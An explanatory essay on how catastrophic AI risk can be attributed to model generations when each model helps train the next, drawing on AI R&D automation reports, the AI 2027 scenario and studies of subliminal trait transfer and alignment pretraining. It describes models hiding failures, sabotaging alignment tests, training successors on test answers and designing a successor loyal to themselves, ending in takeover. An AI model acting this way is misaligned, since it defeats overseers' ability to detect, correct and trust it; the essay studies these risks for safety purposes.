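# Attributing catastrophic AI risk to a stage when its causes span several model generations

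## How one model generation can shape the next

Companies that build large AI models now use existing models to help build new ones. An existing model may write part of its successor's training material, score the successor's answers and write the code that runs the training. A fault in the older model can reach the newer one by any of these routes, and it may do no serious damage until a still later model is capable enough to cause it. Anyone who wants to say how much of the risk of an AI catastrophe belongs to a given stage, meaning a part of AI development marked by how capable its models are, therefore has to decide how to treat causes that lie several models back from the harm.

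Suppose a company trains a model, A, that develops an unintended tendency to hide its own mistakes whenever reporting them honestly would halt its task. The company does not notice, and it uses A to prepare training material for the next model, B. B develops the same tendency, the company's tests miss it again, and B helps train C. C is much more capable than A or B, so the company lets it run computer systems that millions of people depend on. C hides a failure in those systems until nobody can repair the damage.

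The risk is hard to assign to just one of the three models. The fault formed in A, but A could hardly have hurt anyone. B did no harm either, but it gave the company a second chance to catch the fault, and its work passed the fault on to C. C caused the catastrophe because of a disposition it had inherited. Engineers who examined only C might well fix it and then use B to train another model with the same fault.

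A generation here means one model in a line where each model helps train the next. Product names are a poor guide to how many generations there have been. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Anthropic had released none of them when the newspaper wrote about them in November, though its staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their research. A generation can therefore help train the next within a couple of months, before the public has heard of it.

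A model is misaligned when it has goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would reject. A model that writes faulty code because it cannot do better is merely unreliable, but one that can write sound code and slips in a flaw to get past a check is misaligned. Misalignment can begin in any generation. If A and B had been sound and C's own training had gone wrong, C would have had fresh misalignment, which forms in a generation's own training rather than being inherited. In the story, misalignment was instead transmitted from one generation to its successor twice, and nobody caught it.

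### Where a model takes part in training its successor

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples, and rewards for good answers, to shape how it behaves. They can use older models in both phases and in most of the work around them.

The most direct route is the training data. An older model can write example answers for the new one to imitate, and the new model may copy its habits along with the content. The older model can also filter text that people wrote, discarding what it rates as poor. Filtering is harder to check, because people wrote every sentence that remains and each one looks harmless. In the story, A might discard the examples in which an assistant admits an error, and B would then see very few of them. Experiments on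 transmission would have to measure how often traits pass from one model to the next in these ways.

An older model can also shape a newer one by grading its answers. In reinforcement learning, the new model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. People can do the scoring, but it is slow work, so developers often give it to a model. The new model is then trained toward the older model's preferences. If the older model gives slightly higher scores to reports that omit a failure, the new model can learn to omit failures without ever having read an example of such a report.

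A model can also shape its successor by writing training code, which determines what data the new model sees, how rewards are calculated and what is recorded for people to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the constraint on Anthropic's work as Claude wrote more of the code. A company in that position has to slow down, find more reviewers or review less carefully, and less careful review lets bad code through. If A is aligned but mistakenly writes code that rewards the wrong behaviour, B's resulting misalignment is new rather than inherited from A, although A's mistake is still one of its causes.

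Testing comes after training, so a failure there lets existing misalignment through rather than creating it. A model may write the tests, run them and summarise thousands of transcripts for the people who decide whether its successor is fit to use. A misaligned model could use that role to help a misaligned successor pass. The blog author astrangeattractor warns in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems could sabotage experiments on alignment or poison the training of later systems, and that companies may lose oversight of the research process as they automate it. Anthropic's figures, which Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, give some idea of why. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little prompting, were doing the company's research and engineering at any given time. An automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work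 a week, and about 50 of those go to a human.

Last, a model can help choose the direction of research, such as which methods to try, which results to follow up, and what the next model should be good at. People still do most of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) identifies the judgement needed to choose goals as the gap between present systems and one that could design its own successor. Fully automating the whole development loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic wrote of it, "We are not there yet". In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

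### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports how much of the company's research and development AI performs. It rates research tasks on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, at which AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

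The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic names two weaknesses in it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI systems is risky. The second weakness is the same grading problem, now in the measurement of the process itself.

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running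 time had been less than the human total. This is also a company's measurement of itself. An agent that runs for eight hours has not necessarily done what a person does in eight hours, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's account includes other details about the successor's training. The company sorted the text that its agents produced into six phases of AI research, using a list from Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All the categories grew between January and August, and technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its measurements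 preliminary and says that the volume of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. It adds that overall progress will probably lag behind these numbers, because whatever is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the newest figures. METR, a nonprofit, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The blogger thezvi reprints its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, mainly by assisting people and less by working alone. In informal polls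 described by The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between their estimate and METR's is a reason to treat such self-assessments with caution.

METR's assessment comes from outsiders, but nobody else can fully check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check and argues that the details would have helped other developers go faster. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the subject depends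 almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Academic researchers can observe the process directly, at a much smaller scale. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 runs of a test in which an AI agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small pre-trained model's benchmark score through post-training. The agents launched training in 900 of the runs, and on every benchmark they improved on the starting model. But they almost never reconsidered their approach. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts, only 74 (2.1%) changed the training method, the source of data or the sequence of stages.

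The first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly began by adjusting all of the small model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex CLI mostly began with a method that trains only a few and needs less compute. This difference held in every combination of benchmark and starting model. The preference is harmless, and the study did not look for misalignment, but it is a clear case of an older model's habit determining how a newer one was trained. Advice from another AI did little to change the habit. When a second agent reviewed the work, the main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about details and none of its 21 about strategy. But a single instruction from a person in the middle of a run improved the result by up to 17.44 points over letting the agent continue on its own.

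Lim and colleagues also report in a footnote that they used Claude Opus 4.6 for their own experiments because, in preliminary runs, newer Claude models either gave erratic results or contaminated the data, for instance by training the small model on the test questions. They treated this as outside their subject. It would be a central concern for a company that relies on one generation to prepare and test the next, since a successor's good score is uninformative if the successor has trained on the test.

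None of these figures measures how much misalignment passes from one model generation to the next. A model could "lead" a quarter of the research without affecting its successor's dispositions, or do a single job, such as grading, and affect them greatly.

### Why it matters which generation carries the risk

Which generation the risk is attributed to affects where safety work goes. If the risk belongs mainly to the generation in which the fault forms, developers should examine models closely while they are still weak, before they influence a successor's training. If it belongs to the generation that does the harm, developers should focus on limiting what the most capable model can access. Resources for safety work are limited. Raj reports that Anthropic gave about 6% of its research computing to safety in a sample week of July 2026.

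The influence of one model generation on the next also affects when to halt development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. "Low risk" can mean that the model itself will probably do no great harm, or that neither it nor anything it helps to train will, and the second claim needs far more evidence. A halt that covers only one model may also achieve little. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, computing for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% the following week, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

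Liability is also a problem because different companies may have made A and C. In experiments by Lim and colleagues, for example, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. If a model trained this way caused a disaster, courts and insurers would have to decide how far back through the chain of developers liability extends.

Three accounts of causation offer ways to attribute a catastrophe to particular model generations. On the counterfactual account, a generation's fault is a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. On the proximate-cause account, responsibility rests with the cause that law or custom treats as close enough to the harm. On the marginal-contribution account, each generation's share of responsibility depends on how much its fault raises the probability of catastrophe when added to a given set of other faults.

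## Choosing the moment and the comparison before assigning a share

Before applying these accounts, an analyst has to choose which moment in the chain locates the risk, what kind of thing receives a share of it, and which alternative to compare events with. The analyst also has to decide whether to divide up a forecast or explain a catastrophe as though it had already happened. Analysts can easily make these four choices without noticing, and any one of them can change the answer.

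### Which moment locates the risk

In the story of A, B and C, the fault forms in A and the harm arrives with C. The point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the harm, falls between the two. It comes when the failure that C is hiding becomes too extensive to repair, which could be weeks before anyone finds out.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to care about is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This can come before what most people mean by "AI takeover", which is one or more AIs having firm political control of the world. Kokotajlo had career planning in mind, since someone who spends years preparing for useful work may finish too late to affect the outcome, even if no AI yet governs anything.

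He gives three examples. In one, a company still has its superhuman AI agent confined, nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon build their own. There is too little time to convince them of the danger, so it is already too late even if the conquest takes years. In another, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition prevents a slowdown. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

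The risk falls in a very different place in each of these examples. The confined agent has hurt nobody, and the models that eventually do the damage may come from other companies rather than being its successors. The narrow AIs are so numerous that no single generation stands out. The persuasion tools need not be misaligned, since they may be doing exactly what their users want. Locating the risk at the point of no return can therefore mean assigning it to a stage whose model has no fault.

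Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making much the same point about risks to humanity's whole future. Ord gives the example of climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that it may be too late to act long before the worst effects arrive. He recommends concentrating on "the time of action", when people can still change the outcome, rather than on the date of the event.

Focusing on the point of no return is good advice for planning, but that point is hard to pin down because it depends on who is acting and what they can do. An engineer who can only file reports loses her chance to stop C long before a government that can cut the power to its data centre, so the same events have two points of no return, possibly in different generations. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If so,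 it makes more sense to ask how much influence people lost during each generation than to look for a single day.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, shows how far apart the three moments can be. In it, an invented company called OpenBrain uses its models to help build their successors. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues present this as one of many possible futures, and later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later. In the race ending, one of two, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

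OpenBrain's Agent-1 tends to flatter its researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed a task. Agent-2, which OpenBrain trains with Agent-1's help, is mostly aligned. Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and is honest only about things the training process can verify, though it is not working against the company. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets far more training, most of it aimed at success on difficult tasks and only a little at honesty. By September it has goals OpenBrain would reject and is scheming to achieve them.

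Agent-3 is in charge of testing Agent-4 and finds suspicious signs. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as though it had been sabotaging them. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, but in October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. By December, senior officials and members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 directly. The story calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

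Nobody has died yet when the United States and China agree in 2029 to replace Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, with a joint successor called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

| Moment | Date in the story | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| A model first shows dispositions its developers would reject | Late 2025 | Agent-1 |
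| A model first schemes against its developers | September 2027 | Agent-4 |
| The safety team loses its best chance to stop the project | October 2027 | Agent-4 |
| People in general lose control | End of December 2027 | Agent-5 |
| The harm occurs | Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 |

Two people could agree on every event in this story and still name different stages. Someone asking when OpenBrain's models turned against it would say Agent-4, while someone asking when humanity ran out of chances would say Agent-5. More detail about the plot would not resolve their disagreement.

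When misalignment forms is open to dispute. OpenBrain's staff would certainly reject Agent-1's habit of hiding its failures, so on a strict definition the line is misaligned from the start. But that habit is far from scheming to take over, so anyone tracing the cause of the killing has to specify which fault they mean. They also can't follow one goal down the line, because the goals change. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to the scenario that Agent-4 has a jumble of drives left over from training, whereas Agent-5 has one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Consensus-1 serves the interests of both Agent-5 and the Chinese system, so it comes partly from outside OpenBrain's line.

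The date of the harm is the least useful of the three here, because the AIs control it. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. Consensus-1 waits even longer. If it had waited until another model replaced it, dating the risk by the harm would mean blaming that newer model, even though people's chances of preventing the disaster would have been the same. This is a strong argument for Kokotajlo's view. But his date marks the last chance to act, and the best chance may come much earlier. By December 2027, OpenBrain would have been trying to remove a problem already a generation old from a system far more capable than its staff.

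### What receives a share

Each moment in the table points to a generation, but an analyst could instead assign shares to single events, such as a failed test or the October vote. An analyst could also assign them to people, such as the six committee members who voted to continue, or the chief executive, who feigned neutrality while proposing the compromise that let the work go on. Legal responsibility applies to people and companies and has its own rules.

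In the scenario's other ending, as *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Both endings have the same first four models, and the vote separates survival from extinction. If only generations can receive shares, the vote's effect is hidden in Agent-4's total. Assigning shares to events makes that effect visible, but the result is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know which model to examine sooner.

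Mixing the two kinds of list can count the same risk twice, for example by giving one share to Agent-4 and another to the decision to keep using Agent-4. Similarly, Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that OpenBrain got into trouble partly because it trusted Agent-3's research too much. That could count against Agent-3, whose research was unreliable, or against the staff who relied on it. Transmission from A to B raises the same problem because it requires both that B pick up A's tendency and that the company's tests miss it.

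The shares also depend on where one generation stops and the next begins, which can be unclear. In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2, and updates it every day with data that the previous day's version produced. Suppose an analyst decides that generations A, B and C were all necessary for a catastrophe and gives each a third of the responsibility. If a colleague counts a major retraining of B as a separate generation, there are four equal shares, and B's period of development carries half the total instead of a third, even though the models are the same.

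### What to compare events with

To say how much A contributed, an analyst has to compare what happened with an alternative, called the baseline. In the baseline, the company might never have built A, might have built a well-aligned version of A, or might have built the model that a careful developer would have built.

A comparison that removes a model entirely has to include what would have taken its place. Without Agent-4, OpenBrain might have gone on using Agent-3, or the company's Chinese rival, only two months behind, might have taken the lead with a misaligned model of its own. The slowdown ending doesn't show which is more likely, because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by asking what would most plausibly leave humans in control. The default outcome without Agent-4 could be much worse than that ending.

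Comparing a model with a well-aligned version of itself isolates the effect of misalignment more cleanly. But nobody at OpenBrain knew how to build a well-aligned Agent-4, so this comparison shows how much perfect alignment would have helped, but not what anyone could have achieved.

Comparing A with the model a careful developer would have trained is more realistic than comparing it with a well-aligned A, and often attributes a much smaller share of the risk to A. Suppose A had a 40% chance of becoming misaligned in training, and a careful developer could have reduced that to 30%. The overall risk is an average of the risk with a misaligned A and the risk with a well-aligned one, weighted by the chance of each, so each percentage point cut from A's chance of misalignment lowers the overall risk by the same amount. Compared with a well-aligned A, A's share is all the risk that its possible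 misalignment adds. Compared with the careful developer's A, its share is a quarter of that, because a careful developer could have avoided only 10 of the 40 percentage points. The larger figure is better for deciding how much alignment research is worth, and the smaller one for judging the developer's conduct.

AI companies already face a version of this problem when they measure marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a competitor's model and the company's own previous model. Using the previous model is especially misleading when one model helps to train the next. If B inherits A's fault and is no more dangerous than A, its marginal risk is zero, even though B passes the fault on to C.

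Williams and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed when companies compare themselves with competitors, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines in general. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is also unclear whether a baseline that includes current AI should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. In the story, including the company's own systems would make A's fault part of the baseline for judging C.

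Comparing against a world without AI avoids that problem, but it doesn't help divide the risk among generations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating the risk without language models first and then working out how much the models add, but it notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. An AI takeover can't happen in a world without AI, so the comparison would assign the whole risk to all the generations together. An analyst would still have to change one generation at a time to separate their contributions.

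### Forecasting a catastrophe and explaining one

A forecast covers every way things might go wrong, whereas an explanation covers only the way they did. Suppose, as before, that A has a 40% chance of becoming misaligned, and that B and C each have a 10% chance of developing new misalignment. A forecast has to include all three possibilities. If C then causes a catastrophe and investigators establish that A and B were sound, A's misalignment gets no share in the explanation, because it never existed. Prioritizing A on the basis of the forecast may still have been right.

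If the records are too poor to settle what happened, investigators have to work with probabilities again, but the catastrophe is now evidence. Learning that C was misaligned makes it more likely that A was too, because C could have inherited its misalignment from A. Investigators would therefore be wrong to simply reuse the original 40%.

Forecasts also need to account for the size of the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends expressing increases in absolute terms, and the same reasoning applies to shares. A stage that carries half of a 1% risk adds 0.5 percentage points, while one that carries a tenth of a 20% risk adds 2. Ranking these stages by their percentage shares would prioritize safety work on the one that adds less risk.

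Hindsight affects judgements about people as well. When OpenBrain's committee voted in October 2027, the evidence against Agent-4 was circumstantial, and a forecast made that day would have had to allow for the warning signs being false alarms. A reader who knows the ending can say that the vote led to the deaths of nearly everyone, but has to consider what the members knew at the time to decide whether a careful committee would have voted differently.

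## Estimating how often misalignment survives into a successor

A can share the blame for what C did only if A's fault reached C. If the fault had died out in B, investigators would have to look for the cause in C's own training, however badly A had behaved. Blaming an early generation therefore depends on how likely its fault was to be passed on.

The probability that a fault in model A survives into its successor B is the probability that B picks it up multiplied by the probability that the company's tests then miss it. If B picks up A's fault in 80% of cases and the tests miss it in half of those, the fault survives 40% of the time. Published experiments mostly measure how readily a successor picks up a fault, and provide much less evidence about how often a company's tests would miss it.

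Misalignment can pass from one model generation to the next in three ways. The successor can absorb it from data that the older model wrote, without anyone noticing. The successor can also learn it from text about how AI systems behave, which may include accounts of its predecessor. Or the older model can deliberately preserve its own goals when it helps train the new one.

### Unnoticed transfer through model-written data

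Even if a developer filters examples of A's bad habits out of B's training data, B may still acquire them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait from data that has nothing to do with that trait.

In their main experiment, the researchers create a "teacher" by instructing GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers and collect 30,000 replies. A filter discards any reply that contains more than numbers and basic punctuation, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the remaining replies. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on those sequences. The student's training data contains neither the instruction about owls nor any words from the teacher.

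GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees, ten preferences in all, and every student shifted towards its teacher's preference. Students trained on an uninstructed teacher's numbers showed no comparable shift, so training on numbers alone did not cause it.

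Cloud and colleagues then tried a misaligned teacher. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier work had found can make a model misaligned well outside programming. They had this teacher produce number sequences and also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then asked the student trained on these sequences eight neutral questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to judge the answers. Almost 10% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4.1 and fewer than 1% from students of aligned teachers.

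Developers rarely train on random numbers, but they do train on model-written reasoning. So the researchers also had the misaligned teacher solve school mathematics problems and show its working. They removed wrong answers and anything a judge model flagged as hinting at misalignment, which cut 56% of the teacher's output. About 8% of the student's answers to the neutral questions were still misaligned, against less than 1% for the controls. Some endorsed eliminating humanity, which was far worse than anything in the training data.

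The evidence suggests that the filters did not miss subtle hints. A language model did no better than chance at identifying the teacher's trait from the data, and showing the student the same data in its prompt, without training on it, had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher takes one small training step of size ε in the direction *t*, which makes it fonder of owls. The student then takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on some inputs *x*, which need have nothing to do with owls. Let *gᵢ(x)* be the direction in parameter space that raises the network's *i*-th output fastest. The teacher's step has changed that output by about ε(*gᵢ(x)* · *t*), and the student's step, *s*, works to close that gap. If the student's training penalises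 the squared difference between the outputs,

*s* · *t* ≈ 2ε × the average over *x* of Σᵢ (*gᵢ(x)* · *t*)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the sum is positive, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher's training rewarded, which in this case means a stronger preference for owls. The sum should be zero in practice only if someone engineers it. The real experiments don't meet these assumptions because they take many training steps and use filtered samples of text. The theorem also gives only the direction of the push, not its size.

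The transfer depends on the student and teacher starting with the same parameters. If the student began with different ones, most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's would come from that difference, and little from the owl training. Consistent with this, traits did not reliably pass between GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers partly restored the transfer by first training the student to copy the teacher's initial outputs.

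B meets this condition if it starts from the same pre-trained base as A. If the company pre-trains B from scratch, it probably does not, though imitating a great deal of A's output might make B similar enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites recent work that found transfer between different models when the questions used to generate the data covered a wide range of subjects.

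Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's parameters and training a small add-on. In the open-weight models they studied, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 12.9% without one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, dropped subliminal learning from a study of deliberately misaligned models because they could not produce it reliably.

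This is a serious objection to treating subliminal learning as a general feature of AI development, but it doesn't settle the matter for commercial models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and Nief and colleagues could not examine the cases where the effect had been most dependable. There is also evidence that the effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the text contradicted it.

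A successor may also end up with a different fault from its predecessor's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 30 colour preferences, a teacher's preference for one colour could raise the student's preference for another. If misalignment behaves the same way, a company that tests B only for A's known fault could miss the one B inherited, and investigators might then mistake it for a new fault.

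### Whether traits grow, hold or fade over repeated cycles

A's fault has to survive two transfers to reach C, so the analyst also needs to know what happens when training repeats. A trait could strengthen each time a model learns from its predecessor. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including misalignment, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a superstitious optimism called "lucky". The researchers gave an initial model one trait, then trained each later model on its predecessor's output. Unlike the number sequences, this output could show the trait openly. Another model scored the trait's strength out of 100, and the researchers counted the trait as growing if a model from the fourth cycle or later scored at least 15 points above the first model.

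| Training method | Starting point for each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the predecessor's answers | The same initial model | Trait held or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents the predecessor wrote | The same initial model | Trait held or faded; it grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preference training | The previous cycle's model | Trait grew, sometimes to an extreme |
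| Preference training | The same initial model | Trait mostly held or faded |

The rare cases of growth under supervised fine-tuning were fragile. The lucky trait grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. They reran one experiment in which the lucky trait had grown ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, and the trait never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten reruns. With more data, traits tended to hold steady, and one persisted for at least 20 cycles.

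Growth of the trait also tended to damage the model. One model in which it grew ended up answering in strings of emojis, which a developer would surely notice. Preference training is more worrying because the models stayed fairly coherent while the trait grew, although their sentences became much shorter. In this method, the model learns to favour one answer from each pair it sees. Roe and colleagues took the favoured answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the newest version. Each cycle therefore pushed the same parameters further in the same direction, whereas some of the trait is lost each time a fresh model learns by imitation.

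Traits grew in conditions closer to those at a company that keeps updating one set of parameters, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in the scenario *AI 2027*, and held steady or faded in conditions closer to those at a company that starts each model from a clean base. But these experiments used small datasets, single-turn prompts and models from only two families, Qwen 3 and Llama 3, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models.

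Subliminal transfer can also continue for many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the owl experiment as a chain, training a fresh copy of a small Qwen model at each step on filtered number sequences generated by the previous model. The starting models mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, each step preserved about 90% of the previous rate on average. If every step had reduced the rate by the same proportion as the first, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in about 0.3% of answers.

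A model could also have the trait without showing it. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving models on all 20 test prompts. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the untreated model's internal activity made it mention owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. A company that tests B in only one setting could therefore miss a fault that appears in another.

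The trait probably persisted more in these chains than it would with a randomly chosen starting model. The researchers chose the starting models for two of the three main chains because most of those models' output passed the filter. They had trained eight such models that differed only in random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The trait did not pass on in a separate chain whose starting model produced very little usable output. Two models that look equally faulty in tests can thus pose very different risks to their successors.

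### Text about AI that reaches later training sets

By the time a company pre-trains C, its web data may include news reports about A, research papers on A's failures and fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The third learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly in high-stakes situations. The fourth had the same mix, except that the AIs in its synthetic documents behave well.

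The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions that offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents to match only some of the questions, so that the rest would test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pre-training data | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
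|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect on both sets of questions. The bad examples had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. The model trained on ordinary text was close to random guessing, which would produce 50% misaligned choices. Still, the filtered model's lower misalignment scores suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

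Post-training reduced these differences without removing them. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on bad examples now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Other ways of adding the bad examples left a lasting increase in misalignment, so the result depends on how and when the text enters training.

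Attribution depends on what the text is about. If C becomes misaligned from training on reports of A's misconduct, A is one of the causes, even though A wrote none of C's training data. If C picks up the same behaviour from old science fiction, the misalignment is new and A is not a cause. The study supports the general idea that models learn how to behave from descriptions of AI, but it didn't compare reports about a predecessor with other writing, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

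### A model's choice about its successor

The study by Tice and colleagues is also relevant to whether a model would deliberately pass on its goals. One of its questions comes from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. In the question, the model imagines designing and training its successor. It can choose techniques that make the successor adopt the goals its developers specified, or techniques that make the successor loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow the developers' specification.

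This question measures only a stated choice. The model trains nothing, so its answer doesn't show whether it would act that way or could succeed. The misaligned option also combines loyalty to the model's own values with deception, and a model might reject it because of either. The percentages in the table pool this question with thousands of others, so they don't estimate how often a model would favour itself when training a successor.

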